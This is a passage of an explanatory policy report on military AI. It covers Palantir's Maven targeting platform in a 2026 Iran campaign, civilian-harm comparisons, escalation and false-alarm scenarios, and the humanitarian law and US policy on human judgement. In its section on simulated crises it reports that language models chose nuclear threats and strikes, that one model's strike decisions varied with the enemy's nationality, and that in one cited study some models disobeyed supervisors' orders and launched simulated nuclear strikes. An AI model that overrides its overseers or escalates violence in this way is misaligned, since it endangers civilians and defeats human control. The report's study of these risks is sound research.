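Published totals for later in the campaign differ slightly. The Trump administration reported 11,000 US targets at about day 32. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 at one month. Heinrichs, in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, gives more than 13,000 in under six weeks. At 300 to 500 targets a day, going from 11,000 to 13,000 would take four to seven days, so O'Connor's "one month" is probably a rounded date.

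Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the first days of the Iran campaign with earlier campaigns. The last column below is its count of civilian deaths divided by its count of targets.

| Campaign | Targets per day | Civilian deaths recorded | Deaths per 100 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaza, first month, 2023 | About 478 | More than 6,000 | About 42 |
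| Lebanon, first day, September 2024 | 1,600 | At least 271 | 17 |
| Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | Just under 20 | At least 258 | 26 |
| Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 75 | More than 200 | 22 |
| Iran, first four days, 2026 | About 1,000 | More than 1,100 | 28 |

The last column is very rough. The Gaza figure assumes that the pace of the first 23 days lasted all month. The 2026 death toll comes from the Iranian documentation group HRANA, while Airwars counted the others. A "target" can be one vehicle or a whole headquarters. Airwars also warns against estimating civilian harm from the number of strikes, because population density, intelligence and the rules of engagement all affect that harm.

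Even so, the comparison offers little support for the idea that a faster campaign makes each strike deadlier, and none for the claim that newer software makes strikes safer. The United States hit fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen and the two allies hit about 1,000 a day in Iran in 2026, but deaths per target were similar. Total deaths still rise with the pace, and at these rates, strikes in the first days in Iran killed about as many civilians each day as the Yemen campaign did in 52 days.

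### Maven's capacity and its users

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official credited language models with the same fivefold increase, so Manson's figures may not be independent evidence.

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed 160,000 in 32 days, about 15 times as many as US forces struck. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the target list had been "mostly exhausted". A staff with this much spare capacity could examine many candidates and strike only the best-documented ones. It could also add people or places it would once have considered too minor to bomb, as Israel reportedly did in Gaza.

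Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nine months after the opening strikes, which supports his point. But a campaign can fail because of its strategy even if every target is correct, so this failure is not evidence about Maven's accuracy. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

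Sankar's claims about planning time also vary. His claim of 1,000 strikes in four hours works out to about 14 seconds per strike. In March 2026 he said that one person had spent two weeks on about 2,000 targets for the Iran war, which is about five minutes per target if that person worked 12 hours a day. He may have been describing different parts of the work, but a person could check much more in five minutes than in 14 seconds.

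Manson's best-known example of a Maven user is an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to accept it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why Maven had flagged them. His behavior closely resembles that of a reviewer who stops checking because most proposals are good, and his account is evidence that this happens outside the laboratory. However, nothing links him to the Iran war, and it isn't known how many of the proposals he accepted were wrong. His clicks may also have confirmed detections for someone else to examine rather than approving strikes.

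A user who clicks to accept a detection confirms only as much as its label specifies. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, which supplied some early algorithms, found finer categories too difficult and used only "people" and "vehicles". Some objects covered as few as three pixels. A user who accepted "person" could not know from the label whether it was a man, a woman or a child, though experienced drone analysts could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a shopping basket. Manson stresses that the algorithms have improved since then.

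### What would isolate the effect of AI

None of the four campaigns shows how similar strikes would have turned out without AI, so researchers cannot measure what AI changed. Israel introduced large-scale AI targeting and looser limits on civilian deaths in the same war. In Somalia, the rules changed eight months before the software arrived. In Iran, the same platform handled so much of the targeting that there may be few strikes without it to compare.

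The US military can't always establish whether it used AI in a particular strike. In February 2024 it struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official said that Maven had helped to choose targets. A strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military acknowledged that its strike had probably killed him, but later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part.

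The most useful data would be a log of every proposed target, including the rejected ones. Each entry would need to record whether a person or a model proposed the target, the software version in use, what evidence the reviewer opened and for how long, which weapon the staff chose and how many civilian deaths they expected. Without the rejected proposals, nobody could tell whether few mistakes got through review because the system made few or because the staff caught many.

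Investigators would then have to find out whom each strike had killed, ideally without knowing whether AI had proposed it, since they might otherwise search harder for victims of AI-assisted strikes. They would also need to examine a random sample of strikes, including some that drew no complaints. A strike can follow procedure and still kill civilians, so checking compliance cannot replace this work. In an inquiry that The Intercept (2023) published, the Pentagon acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures.

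With those records, an army could introduce new software to some headquarters a few months before others while keeping the rules the same for all. It could also give a random sample of AI proposals for fixed targets a longer review and count how many more errors the reviewers caught.

Researchers would need about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from 14% to 20%. The Somalia analysis had 64 and 153. The Iran campaign had easily enough strikes, but researchers could use them only if someone kept the logs and investigated the results.

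The United States has been publishing less. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts a record 132 US strikes there in 2025 and notes that AFRICOM sometimes omits even the location. With fuller records, those strikes would have tested current software much better than the ones from 2017.

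Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster. He added that militaries rarely get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask developers for them.

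## Simulated crises and false alarms that could widen a war

The mistakes described so far did their damage where the missiles landed. A mistake can also escalate a conflict, increasing its scale or violence, up to the use of nuclear weapons. No AI decision-support system is publicly known to have started such an escalation. The evidence comes from a past false alarm, simulated crises and reasoning about how one step could lead to the next.

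### A false warning acted on

Suppose a satellite detects a flash over an enemy missile field. Software classifies it as a launch, a duty officer passes the warning up, and a head of state has minutes to decide whether to fire back before the missiles land.

A sensor that works on a different principle, such as ground radar, can stop this chain early by showing an empty sky. It helps only if the officer can see that the two sensors disagree, which a single combined confidence score might hide. The officer can report doubt if the rules allow it, and the leader can wait, which is much easier if some of the country's weapons are on submarines that would survive an attack.

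False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis because people then have more reason to believe them. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 500, two-thirds of alarms are real, though the system is no more accurate than before.

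### A wrong strike that looks deliberate

Suppose an army's old file lists a building as an enemy radar post, but military advisers from a nuclear-armed ally of the enemy have since moved in. The army strikes the building and kills thirty of them. The ally's leaders can't believe that an army with such good satellites didn't know the advisers were there, so they sink one of its country's ships. That country's government sees the sinking as unprovoked and hits back.

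A recent photograph of the building might have prevented the strike. Afterwards, the attacker can quickly admit the mistake and show the outdated file. The ally can respond without force, as China did after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, when it protested and cut some contacts with Washington. If the ally sinks a ship, the attacker can still choose not to retaliate.

An explanation has to arrive within hours or days to affect these decisions. The US government had still not named the causes of the Minab strike almost nine months later. Even a prompt explanation may not be believed, because a government that had struck on purpose would also blame its software.

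### Systems that react to each other

Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and both use software that recommends responses. One side's software detects drones gathering and recommends switching on air defence radars. The other side's software classifies the radars as preparation for an attack and recommends jamming them. The first side's software then recommends striking the jammers. If each move takes 30 seconds and the leaders need 20 minutes to assemble, the armies could make 40 moves before anyone senior intervenes.

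Officers approve every move in this example, but each officer sees only the latest proposal, which may look sensible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems may keep recommending escalatory actions because they optimise for tactical results and give too little weight to political consequences. A system that ignores the political risk could recommend destroying a jammer because that would stop the jamming.

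Commanders can help prevent a false alarm from escalating by letting staff switch on radars but requiring higher approval for jamming or for any strike across the border. They can also keep forces further apart or impose a delay after each exchange. If strikes have begun, a direct line between the two headquarters gives leaders a chance to stop them. However, an enemy who really is attacking would benefit from the delay these measures cause.

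### Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces

Suppose an army uses AI to find trucks that carry conventional missiles, and its enemy keeps ten nuclear missiles on similar trucks. If the army has a 50% chance of finding each nuclear truck, independently of the others, its chance of finding all ten is 0.1%. At 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. The enemy's leaders don't know the true figure and may assume the worst. They scatter the trucks and authorise local commanders to fire if communications fail. The first army sees the trucks moving and fears an attack, so both sides now have a reason to fire first.

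The army can exclude nuclear units and their communications from its target lists, but it must be able to recognise them to do so. Its enemy can keep nuclear and conventional missiles on clearly different vehicles, or put some nuclear weapons on submarines. The enemy's leaders can keep launch authority for themselves even after scattering the trucks, and tell the army why the trucks are moving. A promise not to attack the trucks helps less, because the army could still find them if it changed its mind.

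### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer on duty at the command centre, suspected a false alarm. He waited for confirmation, which never came, instead of immediately passing on the warning as real. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

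In later interviews, Petrov said he had never been certain the alarm was false, but he gave several reasons for reporting it as false. He had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, so five missiles made little sense. The warning system was new and he didn't fully trust it. The alarm had passed through its automatic checks suspiciously quickly, and ground radar detected nothing.

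The small number of missiles was strong evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose that two-thirds of alarms in a crisis are real, that only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and that 90% of false alarms would show a similar number. The chance that the attack is real then falls to about 2%. Software that examines each flash separately can't make this inference. But it depends on being right about the enemy's plans, and it would have failed if the United States had planned to open with a small strike on Soviet command posts.

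It is less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning for the same reasons he did. The public learned of his role only in the 1990s, and much of what is known about his thinking comes from his own recollections. Still, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of that month, and leaders who were told that a warning was genuine would have had very little time to question it.

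The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to check their machine. Petrov was right to doubt his, and he had independent grounds for doing so and a second kind of sensor to consult. An officer told only that an attack was 95% certain would have had no such grounds and no other sensor to check.

### The first language-model simulations

The studies that began the current debate used models that are long out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of countries. All five showed some hard-to-predict escalation. The models tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some produced justifications based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

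*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis in which five models chose from 27 actions. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and it was the only model that had not been further trained with rewards for outputs that people preferred. This suggests that such training restrains models, but one model is little evidence. Overall, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

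Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Later papers differ on how strong the result was. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change with the scenario. The comparison with experts is valuable because a model that escalates often may still escalate less than human experts would.

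### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models played 21 games over 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions. The actions were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each had a hidden score, such as 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

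In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a score of 450 or more. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight concessions. After one model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, the median of its highest scores was 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, that median rose to 900 and it won six games out of eight. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that research on simulated nuclear crises found a pronounced escalation bias in leading models under time pressure. If they mean Payne's games, their description fits GPT-5.2 much better than Claude.

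The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A deadline in the story also did not reduce the time the models had to work out an answer, so it is a poor substitute for the time pressure that affects people.

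The 95% figure may include games in which models threatened nuclear attacks but nobody carried one out. Payne describes it as tactical nuclear use, but it counts any score above 450, including 850 and 950, which are threats to attack cities. He reports three cases in which a model made such a threat without the nuclear use that would have given it full weight in the scoring. If these came from three different games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, actual use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

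News coverage introduced another error by blaming the models for accidents that the simulation generated. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that unintended escalations occurred in 86% of games because the models exceeded what their own reasoning called appropriate. To imitate accidents, the simulation randomly replaced some choices with more violent ones, with a probability of 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action. At 10%, a game with 20 such actions would have an 88% chance of at least one accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, a random accident had escalated its less extreme choice.

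The scoring also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded more. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The absence of concessions is much less surprising under these rules than it would be in a real crisis, where a leader might give up a province to save a city.

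The rules don't fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted the full 40 turns. Two copies of Claude made nuclear moves by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. This matters for the border example because an army that tests its own system alone won't learn how it behaves against another system.

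### Newer tests and one model's conflicting results

Touchent tested nine models on a single decision at the end of a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. He ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition, even when their side was already winning.

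Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to language. When its side was already certain to win, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. In a separate test using an English prompt, an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while with an instruction to reason in Japanese the rate was 37%. A sentence about which language to reason in can therefore change the advice more than most facts about the crisis would.

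In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios rather than a game. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about crisis escalation, the models chose between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or use. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but nearly all of those were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

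GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent who can't retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole crisis | Reached 450 or more in 64% of its appearances, but never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a written scenario | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

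These results show how one model responds to different rules, so they can't all describe a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons, and none of them gives the probability that the model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real military staff.

Some of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A low rate per answer can add up over a long crisis. If a model chose nuclear use in 1% of its decisions and a crisis required 30 independent decisions, the model would choose nuclear use at least once in 26% of crises.

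The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, a staff that asks only once could receive that advice without knowing that the model usually answers differently. Asking five times would usually reveal the disagreement with little extra effort.

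Changing the leader's country had a larger effect than adding sentences about survival and nuclear strikes. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for a North Korean leader and 10% for an American one. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The enemy's nationality may also affect whether a model chooses to strike. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test was small and informal, but any headquarters could run the same check by swapping country names in its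 own prompts.

The cause of this escalation is still unclear. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, answers the question in its title with "We Don't Know".

### Advice and command

In most of these studies, a model's choice takes effect at once or counts as the result. In a headquarters, its recommendation would have to pass through staff officers, commanders and political leaders. Suppose a model proposes a nuclear threat in 20% of cases, the staff forward half of those proposals, and leaders accept 5% of the ones they receive. The model's advice would then lead to a threat in 0.5% of cases.

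That figure depends on the assumption that people judge each proposal independently. The cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, but participants in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues gave in to it most of the time. An option can also influence leaders who reject it. If a list includes a nuclear threat, bombing an airfield may look like the moderate choice. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help normalize such threats.

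A model that can act through other software can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. An army can prevent this by not connecting the model to anything that can carry out an order, which is much more reliable than instructing the model in a prompt.

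Short deadlines weaken human review even when the AI is not connected to any weapons. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, says military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have extremely little time. Zhao and Payne both doubt that any country will soon give machines control of its nuclear weapons.

### The case that AI could prevent a wider war

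Leaders have often misjudged their enemies because they lacked information, and software could supply some of it. A program that compared the flashes Soviet satellites detected in 1983 with the positions of the sun and clouds might have identified the false alarm in seconds. Another could recognise an alarming troop movement as an exercise the enemy holds every autumn. Software could also trace a mistaken strike to an outdated file quickly enough for the attacker to explain what happened.

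Some simulation evidence supports this optimism. In Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given scenarios about a crisis, a border dispute and diplomacy chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. He suggested that the language of diplomacy makes models answer like responsible leaders. In one of his 2026 games, Claude recognised that each side might mistake the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated.

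However, a few large errors in predicting an enemy's moves could matter more to a leader deciding whether to fire than all the accurate predictions. Claude predicted its opponents' moves to within 50 points on Payne's hidden scale 66% of the time, but it underestimated them by 200 points or more in 6% of predictions. In one game, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, just before GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

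*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which questioned models during a war still under way in early 2026, found a similar limit. The models reasoned most reliably about economics and material constraints, and less consistently about signalling and unstable leadership. They may therefore help more with estimating how long an enemy's fuel will last than with judging whether its threat is a bluff.

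The claim that machine advice is steadier also lacks evidence. Software doesn't panic or tire, but models often changed their answers to the escalation questions when Jensen and colleagues asked them again. People might do the same, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. To test the claim, researchers could give the same scenarios to officers who work alone and to officers who use a model, then compare how often each group misreads an enemy's intentions.

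Better information can calm one side while frightening the other. Software that tracks every enemy missile truck might reassure the side using it that no attack is coming, but the enemy's leaders would know that their trucks are easier to destroy. An army could reduce this danger by using AI to check its own warnings and records, which doesn't expose anyone else's forces.

### What governments have promised

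Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves out North Korea and Israel. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, also states in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

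A promise that a person will make the final decision does little to protect against errors in early warning. A president could be in full control of the decision and still start a nuclear war by mistake because of a false alarm. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That covers warning, but it does not exclude AI from it, and a person who only watches a combined confidence score might satisfy the wording. It would be more useful to promise that an officer sees the separate sensor readings and is allowed to report that a warning looks false.

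Governments may also have a reason to weaken human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because the other side doubts that anyone could stop the launch. A country could publicly stand by its promise of human control while hinting that its forces would respond automatically. Other governments would struggle to check either claim because they can't inspect the country's software.

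These promises also apply only to nuclear weapons. The strike on the advisers' building, the jamming of a radar and the search for missile trucks are conventional operations, which officers well below a head of state can approve.

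## What law and policy require of human judgement

Humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that regulate how armies fight, binds anyone who plans, approves or carries out an attack. Its duties are much older than AI, and it doesn't prescribe which tools people use to meet them, so an officer using Maven has the same duties as one using a paper map.

### The duties of whoever approves an attack

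The main written source of the law on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic duties as customary law, which binds every state.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house that served as a militia office last year normally lost that status when the militia moved out, even if the target file still lists it as a military objective.

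Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Because the rule concerns expected harm, a commander can comply with it and still kill more civilians than she foresaw, or violate it with a strike that kills nobody.

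The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, explains that what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances at the time, including operational constraints. Verification comes before proportionality, so a large expected military advantage can't excuse a commander who never checked whether the target was military.

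Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. No pursuit came, but the judges acquitted him on the Finnmark charge because the danger had looked real given what he knew. The standard doesn't protect a commander who ignored easily available evidence.

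Commanders get more and more of their information from software. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output involved.

### Three minutes to decide

A commander receives a proposal that labels the truck under the tarpaulin a rocket launcher, with a score of 92%. It recommends a bomb from a jet overhead and predicts two civilian deaths. The engine is running, and her staff expect the truck to leave in three minutes. The screen doesn't show which sensors or reports produced the label.

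In three minutes, she can open the drone video, ask an analyst whether a second source supports the label, and ask whether a smaller bomb would do. The law requires these checks if they are feasible. They may also give her grounds of her own for a decision, in which case the software's hidden reasoning matters much less.

Lawyers disagree about whether she may approve the strike if the video link has failed, the analyst is busy and she has only the proposal.

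The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, gives its view in the opening observations of its study *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Arthur Holland Michel. It says commanders may use software, which may help them meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. But relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". On this view, a commander who has only that output should normally hold fire, though "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions.

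Human Rights Watch takes a stricter position. It argues that users who can't see that an output is unreliable can't meet their legal obligations, because they are applying the law to information they can't test. It lists several reasons the basis for an output may be hidden, including the model's complexity, secrecy, missing documentation, and lack of time or training. A headquarters could address some of these problems without changing the model, for example by attaching the source reports to each proposal.

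The more permissive argument is that commanders have always relied on reports they couldn't check themselves, such as an analyst's identification or a tip from an informant whose name is secret. Corn says AI is only as good as its data, and that the same is true of people. If the software had a good record with similar vehicles in similar terrain, relying on it could be reasonable. But Lyngaas also reports that a commander or her advisers must know where their intelligence comes from. Even on this view, a proposal would be hard to defend if nobody on the staff knew its basis.

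How certain she must be is also disputed. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. Since July 2023, the US military's law of war manual has also instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets a percentage. Even if one did, the 92% on her screen would not show whether she had met it, because a detector's score can be far too high in unfamiliar terrain.

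In the April 2026 legal essay *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that a higher score would not solve the problem, because the law requires a different kind of judgement. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part, so an officer has to consider what the civilian is doing at that moment. Villar argues that software that turns correlations in data into finished target profiles deprives the officer of that context.

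This objection is stronger when the target is a person than when it is a truck, because a truck carrying a loaded launcher is a military objective whatever its driver intends. Human analysts also give commanders finished proposals, but a commander can ask an analyst why he or she suspects someone. Villar accepts that software leaves human judgement intact if it only presents information, so a target profile that linked to its evidence would answer part of her objection.

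It also matters who imposed the three-minute limit. In this example the enemy did, by starting the engine. Human Rights Watch argues that the army couldn't use the shortage of time to excuse skipped precautions if the commander had three minutes because her own headquarters wanted to hit 1,000 targets that day. A government could reply that military considerations help determine which precautions are feasible, and that hitting everything at once protects its pilots. That reply is much more convincing for air defence radars than for a warehouse. The ICRC points out that US Army guidance from 2016 recognised "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

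If the truck turns out to be a water tanker, the commander's honest mistake is not usually a war crime. That is why the UN mission's finding on Minab depended heavily on what those who approved the strike knew.

### "Human in the loop" as a legal standard

No rule in Additional Protocol I requires a "human in the loop". The phrase describes where a person sits in a process, and Villar argues that it blurs the difference between control and judgement. Control is the ability to intervene in time, while judgement is the ability to assess an attack against the law. An officer with a reject button but no evidence has control but cannot make that assessment.

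The ICRC says judgement can be lost when a system combines analyses that several people once made separately into a single output, leaving the user able only to approve or reject the whole plan. In the truck example, the commander would no longer decide separately whether the truck is a launcher, whether the bomb is suitable and whether the expected harm is acceptable. She would decide only whether to trust the system. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can challenge an output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate.

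In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that a decision support system can become autonomous in practice if people passively approve its recommendations. A workable legal standard therefore has to cover how an army uses a system, including who may authorise an attack, on what evidence and how quickly.

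The Pentagon still says that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", as an official told Bloomberg News in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but this does not specify which decisions are critical. The same article reports that the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI will initiate actions and people will monitor them, whereas people initiate the actions at present.

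An attack would then go ahead if the crew were too busy to stop it, as with automatic air defence. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

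American delegates have argued in international talks that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This is sensible, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets should not need the same human involvement as a drone used to hunt people. But an officer can't use that standard to decide whether 14 seconds per target is enough.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand the controls, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from the operator.

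Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces can use them. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. Among other things, they check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before its first use, they also check that the army has a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

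The table applies the directive's definitions to four examples.

| System | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that homes on an aircraft a pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised air defence battery that automatically fires at missiles attacking a staffed base | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, if it is for time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
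| Headquarters software that lists proposed targets | Probably outside the directive | No |

The drone counts as autonomous because a model of tank is only a general class of target. It would be semi-autonomous only if an operator selected a particular tank or formation. The missile and the battery are exempt from the senior review but still need testing and a legal review.

The directive probably doesn't cover software such as Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that Maven also performs, such as identifying potential targets and drawing operators' attention to them. The rules on testing and displays apply when those functions are part of a missile battery, but apparently not when a headquarters runs them on a map and sends the result to the same battery by message.

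CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's dictionary offers some support, since it defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with the related equipment and personnel they need. But a broad reading could require weapons testing for every map and database, which would delay routine software repairs. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm.

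The exclusion also affects updates. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or the places where forces intend to use it change beyond what the earlier approval covers. If Maven is not a weapon system, the directive would not have required a senior review to remove Claude or retrain the image algorithms for Ukraine.

Even for weapons, the directive deals poorly with stale data. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", mainly attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a file wrongly lists a family's house as a militia office, the operator does intend to hit that house. A lawyer could argue that the operator intended to hit a militia office and not a family, but the definition doesn't make clear whether the strike would count as unintended.

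### The 2026 revision and the Pentagon's position

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hurried revision could put American and allied troops at risk.

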